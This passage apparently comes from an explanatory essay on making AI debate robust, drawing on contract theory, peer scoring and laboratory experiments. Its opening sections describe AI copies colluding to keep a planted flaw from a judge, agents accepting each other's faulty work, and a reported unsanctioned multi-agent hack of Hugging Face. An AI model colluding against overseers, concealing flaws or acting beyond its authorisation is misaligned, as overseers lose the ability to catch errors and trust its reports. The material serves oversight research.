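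Copies may also find it easier to coordinate. Standard game theory treats B's choice as fixed when A decides what to do. But a system that knows it faces a copy might expect the copy to reason the same way and reach the same decision. It would then compare g with 0 instead of 1, so any positive benefit would favor silence. The same happens if the model gives equal weight to both copies' rewards, because those rewards always add up to zero and even a tiny outside benefit then favors silence.

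It is uncertain whether trained systems would reason this way, and training discourages it. If one copy happens to reveal the flaw, it wins, and training makes similar disclosures more likely. Silence can therefore last only if the copies almost never break it. A model that knew it was in training might have a reason to be that careful, but otherwise it probably wouldn't be.

The overview also proposes letting each debater inspect the other's internal workings and show the judge evidence of bad intentions. This would make a plot easier to prove, so a debater that exposed one would be more certain to win. It would give a debater that benefits from the plot no other new reason to expose it.

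AI agents have already coordinated without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to carry out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the contractors' game. Language model agents began to accept each other's faulty work when the reward favored acceptance and they faced a rule they could not satisfy. Once this had become a habit, removing the reward did not end it. Replacing one of the agents while the reward remained did not end it either, because the others led the newcomer to do the same. The agents' memory of past dealings sustained the habit, and even part of that memory could be enough.

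Telling the agents that complete raw logs could be sent did end the collusion. They read the logs and accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, without anyone monitoring them. The experiment covered one kind of task and did not test whether the habit would be as persistent in price fixing or other collusion. The result suggests that changing the payoffs may not be enough once agents have learned to be silent.

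### Breaking up a coalition

Competition authorities have long tried to make cartel members betray each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts their methods to AI. It proposes rewards for agents that report their own collusion, dedicated whistleblower agents, audits that replay past interactions, and groups that mix different kinds of agents.

A reward for whistleblowing has to account for the gains from silence in future debates as well as the current one. In the patch example, if g is 0.5 and the chance of another debate is 90%, continued silence is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 to each system. Revealing the flaw already brings 1, so the bonus must be more than 4.

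If the designer adds this bonus without taking it from the other system, she creates a new reason to collude. With a bonus of 5, the systems could take turns planting a flaw and exposing it. Each exposure would bring them 6 − 1 = 5 in total, or an average of 2.5 each per debate, far more than they get from silence. Taking the bonus from the system that stayed silent removes this incentive because the rewards again add up to zero. In effect, this makes winning worth more relative to the hidden benefit. But a bonus of any size will fail to influence a system that gives little weight to its reward.

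Using different models makes a shared hidden aim less likely, but it may bring back the problem of an uneven match between the debaters.

### Scoring agents against each other

Bergemann and colleagues study two ways to make one AI agent's reward depend on what another does. The first, peer scoring, rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts the other's.

Their example can be read as two agents inspecting a program. Half the time the program is sound, and neither agent sees a warning. If it is faulty, exactly one agent sees a warning, and it is equally likely to be either one. The human wants to run the program only if it is sound, while both agents always want to run it.

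An agent that sees a warning knows that the other saw a clear result. An agent that sees a clear result thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it by the formula

score = 2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squared probabilities).

For example, if both report "clear", each scores 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9. The full scores are:

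| | Other reports "clear" | Other reports "warning" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports "clear"** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports "warning"** | 1 | −1 |

A further payment offsets each agent's wish to run the program. If the other agent is honest, an agent with a clear result expects 5/9 from honesty and 3/9 from lying, while an agent with a warning expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which the human always makes the right decision.

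Bergemann and colleagues prove much more generally that peer scoring can make agents carry out any feasible plan. The designer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, and no two types may have the same beliefs. She must also be able to make rewards as large as necessary. Bergemann and colleagues compare their result with Crémer and McLean's, which collusion undermined in Laffont and Martimort's model.

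Peer scoring seems to have the same weakness, judging by the scores in the example, although Bergemann and colleagues do not draw this inference. If both agents always report "clear", each scores 7/9 every time, while honest reporting averages 6/9. The human would then run every faulty program. An agent that sees a warning could gain 2/9 by reporting it, so the pact needs enforcement or repeated dealings.

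Another false arrangement needs neither. Suppose one agent always reports "clear" and the other always reports "warning", whatever they see. The first agent scores 1/9 and would score −1 if it switched. The second scores 1 and would score 7/9 if it switched. Neither agent gains by switching alone, so this is a bad Nash equilibrium like the one in shoot-the-liar, and the human learns nothing from the reports.

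Bergemann and colleagues' other method, coupled rewards, is for two agents that each choose an action. The human wants both actions to equal a state θ, which only the agents can see. Agent 1 prefers θ + b₁ and agent 2 prefers θ + b₂. The human doesn't know these biases, but she knows a formula that gives b₂ from b₁, and she knows that the two biases pull in opposite directions. She makes each agent's reward depend on D, the difference between their actions. The only Nash equilibrium is then

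a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁),

a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁),

where η is a positive number that she chooses. As η approaches zero, both actions approach θ.

For example, suppose she knows that agent 2's bias is always a third the size of agent 1's and in the opposite direction. With η = 0.1, their rewards are fines of 7D² for agent 1 and 2D² for agent 2. If b₁ is 0.3 and b₂ is −0.1, they choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. The difference between their actions reveals how biased they are, and the fines correct for that bias.

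The equilibrium assumes that each agent decides alone. If the two maximized their combined payoff, they would choose about θ + 0.11 and θ + 0.09. Agent 1 would gain nearly twice what agent 2 lost, so it could compensate agent 2 if they had a way to transfer value. The human's average error would rise from zero to 0.1.

The formula for the biases matters even if the agents never collude. Bergemann and colleagues note that their method cannot reach the ideal outcome when biases vary freely, and they leave the best design for that case open. Copies of one model are a problem because they have the same bias instead of opposed ones. If both agents had a bias of 0.3 under these fines, both would choose θ + 0.3, and neither would pay a fine because their actions would match.

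## What if the agents are slightly unsure of the facts?

The buyer and seller's game assumes that the good's quality is common knowledge between them. If the buyer announces "low" for a high-quality good, the seller knows he is lying. But two people who inspect the same good sometimes honestly disagree about its quality. Aghion and colleagues asked whether the game still works when both parties are almost certain of the quality. They call such small departures from common knowledge information perturbations.

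### A different signal instead of a lie

Suppose each party sees a signal, "high" or "low", that is nearly always right. In Aghion and colleagues' first example, the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's, which is plausible because what matters is the good's value to him. Let her signal be wrong about 1% of the time and his about 0.01% of the time, and let half of all goods be of high quality. In 40,000 trades, the signals would on average be as follows:

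| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Both see "high"** | 19,798 | 1 |
| **Buyer sees "high", seller sees "low"** | 200 | 1 |
| **Buyer sees "low", seller sees "high"** | 1 | 200 |
| **Both see "low"** | 1 | 19,798 |

Suppose the buyer always reports his signal honestly. A seller who has seen "high" is 99% sure that the quality is high, but then the buyer announces "low". She believes he is honest, so she concludes that he saw "low". In the third row of the table, the quality is low in 200 of the 201 trades with these signals, so she now thinks there is a 99.5% chance that it is low. She also knows that a buyer who saw "low" would refuse the counter-offer and that his refusal would cost her 9, so she doesn't challenge him.

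The buyer can predict this. If he sees "high", he can announce "low" and gain 4, because she will blame the disagreement on her own signal. A seller who expects honesty will never challenge a lie, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Better signals don't solve the problem if his remains much more accurate than hers. If her error rate fell to 0.1% and his to 0.0001%, she would be 99.95% sure that he was right when they disagreed.

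The parties can instead act partly at random. In one equilibrium, a buyer who sees "high" lies 3.9% of the time, and a seller who sees "high" challenges 81% of the "low" announcements she hears. About 79% of those announcements are lies, which is just enough to make a challenge worthwhile. This equilibrium does little harm, because a buyer who sees "high" is usually honest and still pays 14 on average.

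Aghion and colleagues prove that, with these signals, no equilibrium comes close to the original one, in which the buyer never lies and the seller would challenge any lie she saw. They acknowledge that players who randomize might still reach nearly the right outcomes. Sun (2015), in *Three Essays on Implementation Theory*, doubts that real people would randomize in such a game, because doing so is not simple.

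### When a challenge changes the buyer's mind

Aghion and colleagues' second example has a much worse equilibrium. Here, if the two signals differ, the "low" one is probably right. With their error parameter at 1%, the signals in 60,000 trades would be:

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Both see "high"** | 29,997 | 3 |
| **Buyer sees "high", seller sees "low"** | 1 | 150 |
| **Buyer sees "low", seller sees "high"** | 1 | 150 |
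| **Both see "low"** | 1 | 29,697 |

In the bad equilibrium, the buyer always announces "low", the seller never challenges him, and he would refuse the counter-offer if she did. He would not have carried out this threat to refuse when the quality was common knowledge, but he might when they are slightly unsure of it.

A buyer who has seen "high" starts out 99.5% sure that the quality is high. The seller is never supposed to challenge him, so if she does, he has to explain her mistake. Suppose he decides that she saw "low" and challenged him by accident. The quality is high in only 1 of the 151 trades where he sees "high" and she sees "low", so he now puts the chance of high quality at 0.7%. The good is then worth about 10.03 to him on average. Buying it at 6 would give him 4.03 and the coin toss 5.01, so he refuses to buy. The seller foresees this and doesn't challenge him. He pays 10 whatever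 the quality, and the hold-up problem returns.

This is a sequential equilibrium, a refinement of subgame perfection for games in which players have private information. It requires players to act rationally on their beliefs at every point, and it treats unexpected moves as very rare mistakes, but it doesn't restrict which mistakes are more likely. The buyer refuses only if he thinks that a seller who saw "low" is over 200 times as likely to challenge him by mistake as one who saw "high". This belief is strange because a seller who saw "high" has more reason to hope that the buyer will accept, so it is reasonable to doubt that real buyers would play this equilibrium. The failure of honesty in the first example doesn't depend on such a belief.

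### The theorem for all sequential games

Aghion and colleagues' main theorem shows that other sequential games have the same weakness. Take any game with finitely many states and messages that implements a rule f in subgame-perfect equilibrium when the state is common knowledge. If f is not Maskin monotonic, there are small perturbations, which vanish as ε approaches 0, and sequential equilibria σ_ε of the perturbed games for which

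outcome of σ_ε in state θ → a, where a ≠ f(θ),

for at least one state θ. In words, some arbitrarily small uncertainty gives the game an equilibrium with a wrong outcome, and that outcome doesn't approach the right one as the uncertainty disappears.

The proof starts from Maskin's argument that, if a rule is not monotonic, any such game has a bad Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium depends on a threat that nobody would carry out, so subgame perfection normally rules it out. Under common knowledge, nothing the seller does can make the buyer doubt the quality. But if players are slightly unsure of the state, a surprising move can change their beliefs, and carrying out the threat may then become their best reply.

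The theorem needs only perturbations that change the probabilities of the states and signals, not the value of any outcome in a given state. Players care about messages only because of the outcomes they lead to, so they have no preference for honesty or lying in itself. When the perturbation is small, everyone is nearly certain of the state, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain, and so on, but this is still not close enough to common knowledge to rule out the bad equilibrium.

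The theorem doesn't show that every kind of uncertainty creates a bad equilibrium, or that players will choose one if it exists. Under mild conditions, a simultaneous game can implement a Maskin monotonic rule so that slight uncertainty preserves a good equilibrium and has only a small effect on the others. A fixed price of 12, for example, is monotonic, but it gives the seller no reason to make her effort.

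If the parties want their contract to withstand every small perturbation, they lose the main advantage of Moore and Repullo's sequential games, which is that they can implement rules that are not monotonic, such as a price that follows the good's value. Aghion and colleagues argue that even slight uncertainty could change Maskin and Tirole's conclusions, because the irrelevance theorem relies on sequential games.

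They use this result to defend the older idea that ownership matters. In their example, the seller can invest to make high quality more likely, but only the buyer learns the good's value. The good is worth 14 to him if its quality is high and 10 if it is low, and whoever has it can always get 10 for it elsewhere. A seller who owns the good can offer it to the buyer for just below 14. He accepts if the quality is high, and otherwise she gets 10 elsewhere. She therefore earns almost 4 more from high quality, without any reports or fines. If she couldn't sell elsewhere, a low-quality good would go to waste when he refused it.

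### Reporting at the same time

In the first example, the seller ignored her own signal because she heard the buyer's announcement first. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, propose simultaneous report mechanisms, in which nobody hears the other's report before making their own. Sun, who is one of the five authors, describes a version for the buyer and seller in his thesis:

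1. Buyer and seller report the quality at the same moment. If both say "high", he pays 14, and if both say "low", he pays 10.
2. If their reports differ, he pays a fine of 9 and then chooses between buying the good for 6 and a coin toss for it.
3. Buying supports a report of "high", and the coin toss supports "low". The seller ends up with 15 if his choice supports her report and loses 9 if it doesn't.

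When both know that the quality is high, the buyer will choose to buy if the reports differ. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are therefore:

| | Seller reports high | Seller reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports high** | 0, 14 | −1, −9 |
| **Buyer reports low** | −1, 15 | 4, 10 |

If the quality is high, the seller does better by reporting "high", whatever the buyer reports. The buyer expects this and reports "high" too. If the quality is low, the same reasoning leads both to report "low". Shoot-the-liar also used simultaneous reports, but there conflicting reports canceled the trade. Here they give the buyer a choice, and what he chooses depends on the quality.

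Now suppose the parties have the signals from the first example. A seller who sees "high" is 99% sure that the buyer saw "high" too, and she must report before his report can change her belief. If he is honest, she expects about 13.77 from reporting "high" and −8.81 from reporting "low". If he always says "low", she expects 14.76 from "high" and 10 from "low", so she is honest in both cases. Since she is honest, a buyer who sees "high" expects to lose about 0.95 by lying and about 0.01 by telling the truth, so he is honest too.

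The new game also requires weaker assumptions about how players reason. Chen and colleagues show that such games can implement any choice rule under common knowledge if players satisfy initial rationalizability, which means that they are rational and start out expecting each other to be rational, but may conclude anything from a surprising move. In the original game, a seller who hears a lie has to trust that the buyer who told it is rational. The new game removes this requirement because she has already made her report, and at the last step the buyer only has to know what he prefers.

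Chen and colleagues claim that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information about the state. Sun's version of this result assumes private values, meaning that each player's payoff depends only on his own preferences and not on what others know. The 2012 theorem, which seems to contradict the claim because it applies to every finite sequential game, also allows perturbations in which the seller knows something about what the good is worth to the buyer.

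The second example is of this kind, and the new game has a bad equilibrium there too. Suppose both parties always report "low", and the buyer would interpret a report of "high" as a mistake by a seller who saw "low". If she reported "high", he would choose the coin toss and she would lose 9, so she reports "low" even when she sees "high". The new game is therefore better suited to a good whose value depends on the buyer's taste than to a used car with defects that either party might notice.

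Even when the new game works, honest people sometimes pay fines. With the signals from the first example, honest reports differ in about 1% of trades. A seller who wrongly sees "low" when the quality is high reports what she saw and loses 9. Sun shows that a designer can make the fines arbitrarily small by splitting the decision into many small parts, so that each lie gains very little. In an earlier chapter that uses the same idea in a different game, he warns that smaller fines make the game longer.

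### Honest mistakes in a debate

Applying these results to AI debate is an inference, but debate may be less fragile in one respect than the buyer and seller's original game, where slight uncertainty can bring back a bad Nash equilibrium. If every Nash equilibrium of a finite debate leads to the right answer, as Irving and colleagues hope, there is no bad equilibrium to bring back, and slight uncertainty makes wrong answers only slightly more likely.

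A judge's check can also be more reliable than the buyer's test, because the buyer's choice depends on what he believes after the challenge. Whether a program crashes on a certain input, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

But AI systems may be much less certain than Aghion and colleagues' buyer and seller. Suppose two systems each judge correctly whether a program is safe 90% of the time, and both always say what they believe. The judge investigates whenever they disagree and then always finds the right answer. For 100 programs, the results might be:

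| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 81 | 88 |
| **They disagree** | 18 | 4 |
| **Both wrong** | 1 | 8 |

The judge ends up with one wrong answer if the systems' errors are independent, but eight if they tend to make the same errors, even though neither system ever lies. Copies of one model are likely to share errors because they learned from the same data, and the judge would find their frequent agreement reassuring. Assigning one system to argue the opposite side could expose some shared errors, but only if it can find evidence against its own answer.

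The order in which the systems answer can also matter. Suppose the first system is right 99% of the time and the second 90%, with independent errors. For 1,000 programs, they would disagree about 108, and the first would be wrong about 9 of those. If the second system sees the first one's answer and is rewarded only for being right, it does best by always deferring to the first. The judge would then never hear about those 9 errors, and the first system could lie without being contradicted. Each system should therefore commit to an answer before it sees the other's. A zero-sum reward also helps, because the second system gains nothing by agreeing.

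A judge who finds that a claim is false still doesn't know whether the debater believed it. A penalty for losing therefore punishes honest mistakes as well as lies, and if it is too large, it can silence useful warnings. Suppose a system can report a flaw or say nothing, and it earns 1 if the judge accepts the report. The judge accepts every real flaw, and she is also fooled by 30% of false reports. The system's average payoff then depends on the penalty for a rejected report:

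| | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It knows there is no flaw** | 0.125 | −0.4 | −6 |
| **It thinks a flaw is 50% likely** | 0.5625 | 0.3 | −2.5 |

A penalty of 0.25 encourages false reports. A penalty of 1 prevents them but still lets a system report an honest suspicion. A penalty of 9 deters both false reports and honest suspicions, even if a real flaw would be catastrophic. In this example, any penalty above about 0.43 deters lies, and a penalty just above that leaves almost every honest suspicion worth reporting. But the judge can set the penalty at that level only if she knows how often she is fooled.

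One solution is to let systems state how confident they are. Suppose a system's penalty is the squared difference between its stated probability of a flaw and the truth (1 if there is a flaw, 0 if there isn't). If the system believes a flaw is 80% likely, its expected penalty is 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.2 if it reports 100%. Prover-estimator debate also uses stated probabilities, although it needs the stability assumption to keep many small doubts from defeating a true argument.

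A well-meaning but badly informed system still gets a worse score than a well-informed one. This may be useful in training, since it gives the system a reason to investigate more carefully. It is more of a problem if a developer treats a lost debate as proof of dishonesty. Suppose 1 in 100 systems is dishonest, dishonest systems lose 90% of their debates, and honest ones lose 9% through error. The chance that a system that has just lost is dishonest is

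0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%.

Training systems to prefer honesty for its own sake could reduce the need for penalties. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden show that even a very small preference for honesty lets simple mechanisms work when the parties know the facts. But an honest system that is mistaken will still report the wrong answer.

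## Do people and trained AI systems play these games as the theory predicts?

The theory of message games assumes that players reason backward and trust each other to do the same. In one laboratory experiment, people played the last moves much as the theory predicts, but many misjudged what others would do. In another, buyers usually gave up money to retaliate against sellers who had rightly challenged their lies. AI systems could fail differently, because training might never reach the right equilibrium even if the debate has one.

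### Why buyers lie when sellers punish lies

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of the buyer and seller's game on 348 students in Melbourne. The good is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price is half the value he announces. If the seller challenges him, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and may buy the good for 5 more than the value he announced. If he buys, the seller receives that price and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays 25 and nobody gets the good.

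When the good is worth 70, the payoffs are:

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 70, no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| Buyer announces 70, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Buyer announces 20, no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| Buyer announces 20, seller challenges, buyer buys | 20 | 50 |
| Buyer announces 20, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

Each student played ten rounds with perfect information about the good's value. The later moves went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and 4.1% of truthful announcements of 70. Challenged buyers accepted the counter-offer more than 90% of the time if they had lied and always refused it if they had told the truth.

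Yet buyers announced 20 for a good worth 70 in 30.8% of cases, and in about a quarter of cases in the last four rounds. Given how often sellers challenged, lying earned buyers about 23 on average, compared with about 33 for telling the truth.

Some buyers may have hoped to get away with lying, but a stronger motive seems to have been fear that a seller would challenge the truth. In a follow-up experiment with 90 people, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurate predictions of what sellers would do:

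| | Buyers' average prediction | What sellers did |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Challenge a truthful announcement of 70 | 30.4% | 9.1% |

A buyer with these average beliefs would expect about 17 from telling the truth and 37 from lying. Even if he were certain that the seller would challenge a lie, he would still prefer to lie, because a liar who then buys the good keeps 20. An honest buyer who is challenged unjustifiably loses 25, so lying is safer for anyone who thinks the chance of such a challenge is above one in four.

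Aghion and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the seller's right to challenge an announcement of 70. With perfect information, lying fell by 15.6 percentage points overall, and to 7.1% among buyers who had already played ten rounds with less reliable information. This simpler game is enough when only the buyer's preferences are in question, but when both parties have something to report, as in Moore and Repullo's general game, the designer can't always remove the challenges that people fear.

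The honest buyers are just as much of a problem for the theory, because in 72.7% of the cases in which buyers told the truth, their own predictions implied that lying would earn them more. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore came from the buyers' dislike of lying, not from the fines. This gives some support to mechanisms that rely on a small preference for honesty, like those of Kartik and colleagues.

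The follow-up gave buyers more practice, with 30 or 40 rounds, but they still lied in close to 40% of cases in the last five. About a quarter of the buyers lied in all of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of rounds overall, and they told nearly two-thirds of the lies. Someone who always lies never sees how sellers respond to the truth, so nothing corrects his fear. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

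Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that people who write their own contract would discuss how to play the game, which the students in this experiment could not do. Such a discussion might well remove the fear of unjustified challenges. The experiment did not test this, and Aghion and colleagues propose doing so.

### What a little uncertainty does

The students also played ten rounds in which each party saw a separate signal of the good's value. The signals came from draws of colored balls, and in different sessions they were wrong 5% or 10% of the time. The results were:

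| | Perfect information | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer sees "high" but announces 20 | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Seller sees "high" and challenges an announcement of 20 | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Seller sees "low" and challenges an announcement of 20 | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyer sees "low", announces 20 and accepts the counter-offer | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

The rise in false challenges comes from how an honest buyer may interpret a challenge. Suppose he sees "low" and announces 20, and the seller challenges him. If he concludes that the seller saw "high", he has two equally reliable signals that disagree, so the good is worth 45 to him on average and he is willing to buy it for 25. A seller who also saw "low" can take advantage of this by challenging him anyway.

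The rise in lying is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because in the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues find most plausible for selfish players, buyers report their signals honestly and sellers sometimes challenge honest reports. But the share of buyers who were sure that a seller would challenge a lie fell from 42.4% to 25.4%, and buyers grew more afraid that sellers would challenge honest reports. Both changes made lying look better than it was, since sellers still challenged most lies.

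In further sessions the signals were wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%, and buyers lied about as often. This fits the theoretical warning that the game needs something very close to common knowledge. But the theorem is about which equilibria exist, whereas many of these buyers were responding to mistaken beliefs about sellers.

### Revenge against justified challenges

Few buyers in this experiment refused a counter-offer after a lie, but the design made refusal expensive. A buyer who refused gave up 45 to cost the seller 75, or 60 cents for each dollar of harm. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) used a game in which revenge was much cheaper.

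In their game, the seller first chooses how hard to work. Low effort costs her 30 and produces a good worth 120 to the buyer, while high effort costs 120 and produces a good worth 260. The buyer then announces a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20. If he announces 260 truthfully, he pays 190 and both parties earn 70. If the seller challenges him, he pays a fine of 250 and may buy the good for 5 more than the value he announced. If he refuses to buy it, the seller also pays 250, and nobody gets the good.

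Suppose the good is worth v, the counter-offer price is c and each fine is F. A liar who refuses the counter-offer gives up v − c. His refusal costs the seller the price, the buyer's fine that she would have received, and a fine of her own. The price of revenge, per dollar of harm, is therefore

(v − c) / (c + 2F).

For a good worth 260, this gives:

| Buyer announces | Counter-offer | Refusing costs the buyer | Refusing costs the seller | Price of revenge per dollar |
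|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 245 | 15 | 745 | 2 cents |
| 180 | 185 | 75 | 685 | 11 cents |
| 100 | 105 | 155 | 605 | 26 cents |

A buyer who refuses the counter-offer in revenge loses least after a small lie, because the price offered is then only just below the good's true value. The designer can't just lower that price, because it must be high enough that a truthful buyer would refuse it and low enough that a lying buyer would gain by accepting it. It must therefore fall between the announced value and the next possible value above it. A contract that distinguishes finer differences in value thus leaves a liar with less to lose by refusing.

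Larger fines make this worse, although they are harmless in the standard theory, where nobody pays them in equilibrium. By the time the buyer decides whether to refuse, he has already paid his own fine, so a larger fine only increases the damage he can do to the seller.

Buyers in the experiment mostly understated the value by a small amount, and they refused 80% of the counter-offers. Sellers expected this and seldom challenged small lies. The *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) reports that they challenged roughly 20% of them. Buyers expected sellers to let small lies pass. The game failed even though each side predicted the other fairly well, which the fearful buyers in the first experiment did not do.

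The buyers do not seem to have been simply careless, a possibility that Fehr and colleagues consider because refusing cost so little. Careless buyers would also have accepted counter-offers that they should have refused, and buyers did not tend to do this. Two weeks before the experiment, the students had answered a questionnaire about their willingness to punish hostile acts. Buyers who scored high on it were more likely to tell small lies, presumably because they knew they would refuse the counter-offer.

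After ten rounds, either party could drop the challenge procedure before the seller chose her effort, and most pairs dropped it. In theory nobody should have done so, because without the procedure the seller would choose low effort and the parties would earn 50 and 40 instead of 70 each.

### Changing the game

Fehr and colleagues first tried to encourage honesty by lowering the price buyers paid if nobody challenged them. Buyers told fewer small lies and sellers challenged more of them, but many challenged buyers still refused. Only 35% of pairs kept the procedure when given the choice.

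Smaller fines did little better. Buyers told the truth in 34.5% of cases and refused 65% of the counter-offers that followed small lies. Some announced the lowest possible value and then accepted the counter-offer, which makes sense for a buyer who expects to be challenged whatever he announces. Pairs kept the version with smaller fines 36% of the time. By the formula, even a fine of 90, just above the minimum of 85 that the theory requires in the main version, would raise the price of revenge after a small lie from 2 cents to only 3.5, which may be why the smaller fine was not enough.

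In 2014, Fehr and colleagues concluded from these results that there was little hope for such mechanisms unless someone could make them withstand retaliation. The published version of the study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), reports a new game that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

The new game uses the seller's anger to balance the buyer's. Both parties announce the value at the same time. If they disagree, the seller pays her fine immediately and then decides whether to challenge. An honest seller whose buyer lies has therefore already lost 250 because of him, and challenging him no longer puts that money at risk.

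Suppose the prices and fines are the same as before, and the buyer announces 240 and will refuse any counter-offer. In the original game, a challenge costs the seller the price of 175 and a fine of 250, and it costs the buyer 335. She would challenge only if she were willing to pay $1.27 for each dollar of harm to the buyer, and few people are that vengeful. In the new game, a challenge costs her only the price, or 52 cents for each dollar of harm. A buyer who expects an angry seller to challenge him therefore has a reason to tell the truth.

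The new game also has weaknesses. It relies on sellers being about as ready to retaliate as buyers are. The appendix gives an example in which the original game has only truthful equilibria, but the new one has an equilibrium in which both parties understate the value. Fehr and colleagues leave open whether any class of games can implement every price rule no matter how vengeful the players are.

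Chen and colleagues also use simultaneous announcements in their game. They tested it in the laboratory too, and report that it did well at getting parties to tell the truth, with or without uncertainty about the good, and that it led to efficient investment when both parties could invest. The two redesigns address different problems, mistaken inferences and revenge, but share this easy change.

Splitting a decision into many steps keeps fines small. But in an experiment by Sefton and Yavas, cited by Aghion and colleagues, games of this kind with 8 and 12 stages did worse than one with 4, even though only the longer games made honesty the best strategy in theory. In later work with Katok, Sefton and Yavas found that people use only a few steps of backward induction.

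Very simple contracts may avoid many of these problems. Hoppe and Schmitz tested option contracts, which let one party buy at a price fixed in advance. Fehr and colleagues describe the efficiency gains as promising, even when the parties could renegotiate. Such contracts suit cases like this one, in which only the seller invests. The more general games can handle harder cases, but they are more difficult to play.

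### Training a prover and an estimator

AI systems don't have to share these human habits, and a designer can run far more rounds with them than with students. But like the habitual liars, a system that learns by trial and error can learn only about moves that it or the other players make.

Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate, in which one system splits a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. They used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading dataset whose passages often run to several thousand words. The root claim of each debate was that a particular answer was correct.

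Both roles began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters. Two larger commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked the final claim several times and settled it by majority vote.

The training alternated between the two roles:

- **The estimator** learned in every round. Its penalty was the squared difference between its stated probability and the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false.
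- **The prover** learned in every fifth round. Its reward was higher when it found claims that the estimator had misjudged and when its argument led to a correct final answer. A further penalty discouraged it from moving far from the original model.

The estimator's errors varied widely from round to round and did not steadily decline. Its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days.

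A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version shows two of the problems. The prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to one half, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou say in their abstract that the systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their measurements suggest instead that the prover had not learned to play. It had hardly changed, so it had not settled into a new strategy. It also didn't profit from an estimator that always says 50%, which should be easy to beat under the protocol's betting rule. A prover that could recognize a true claim would say "too low" and gain 0.5 every time.

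There are ordinary reasons why it might not have learned. If the main run lasted the full 100 rounds, the prover had only about 20 updates. The models were tiny compared with the systems that debate is meant to oversee, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. The estimator also learned to be accurate, not to win the zero-sum game in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The theorem requires stable arguments, and nothing in the training ensured that they were stable.

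Guan and Hou describe the failures as structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. They announce comparisons with a model that answers directly and with ordinary two-sided debate but report results for neither, so we can't tell from their study whether the protocol did worse than these alternatives. They also cite earlier experiments in which simpler forms of debate improved answers, although those experiments did not address arguments with hidden flaws. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol.

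Their plan for a better test is sensible. They would start with final claims that a program can check, train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then train the two systems together. Debates with deliberately hidden flaws would come last. The original experiment had none, so it could not test whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for.

### Why the right equilibrium may not be where learning ends

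Nothing in the definition of an equilibrium implies that players who start elsewhere will arrive there. A simple zero-sum game shows how they can miss it. Let one player choose a number x and the other a number y, and let the first player's payoff be xy and the second's −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose each repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that would raise their own payoff if the other stood still:

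x → x + ηy,

y → y − ηx,

where η is the size of the step. Each pair of steps multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the players circle around the equilibrium and drift away from it. With η = 0.1, they are about 64% farther away after 100 steps. Different learning rules can fix this example, but the equilibrium itself does nothing to draw the players in.

Training can also miss an equilibrium because a system rarely tries the strategy that leads to it. Guan and Hou trained their prover with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely, and they ran three debates for each question. If the prover would try an honest argument only once in 1,000 attempts, 99.7% of these groups of three would not contain it and so would provide no information about it for training.

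A penalty for moving away from the original model can hold a system back even if training works perfectly. Suppose a system chooses between two strategies, and the better one earns Δ more. If β is the strength of the usual penalty, the best it can do is

new odds of the better strategy = original odds × e^(Δ/β).

If Δ is 1 and the original model used the better strategy one time in 1,000, the trained system would still use it less than 1% of the time when β is 0.5, but about 96% of the time when β is 0.1. The penalty helps keep a model's language intelligible, but it means that the system is no longer playing the game that the theorem describes.

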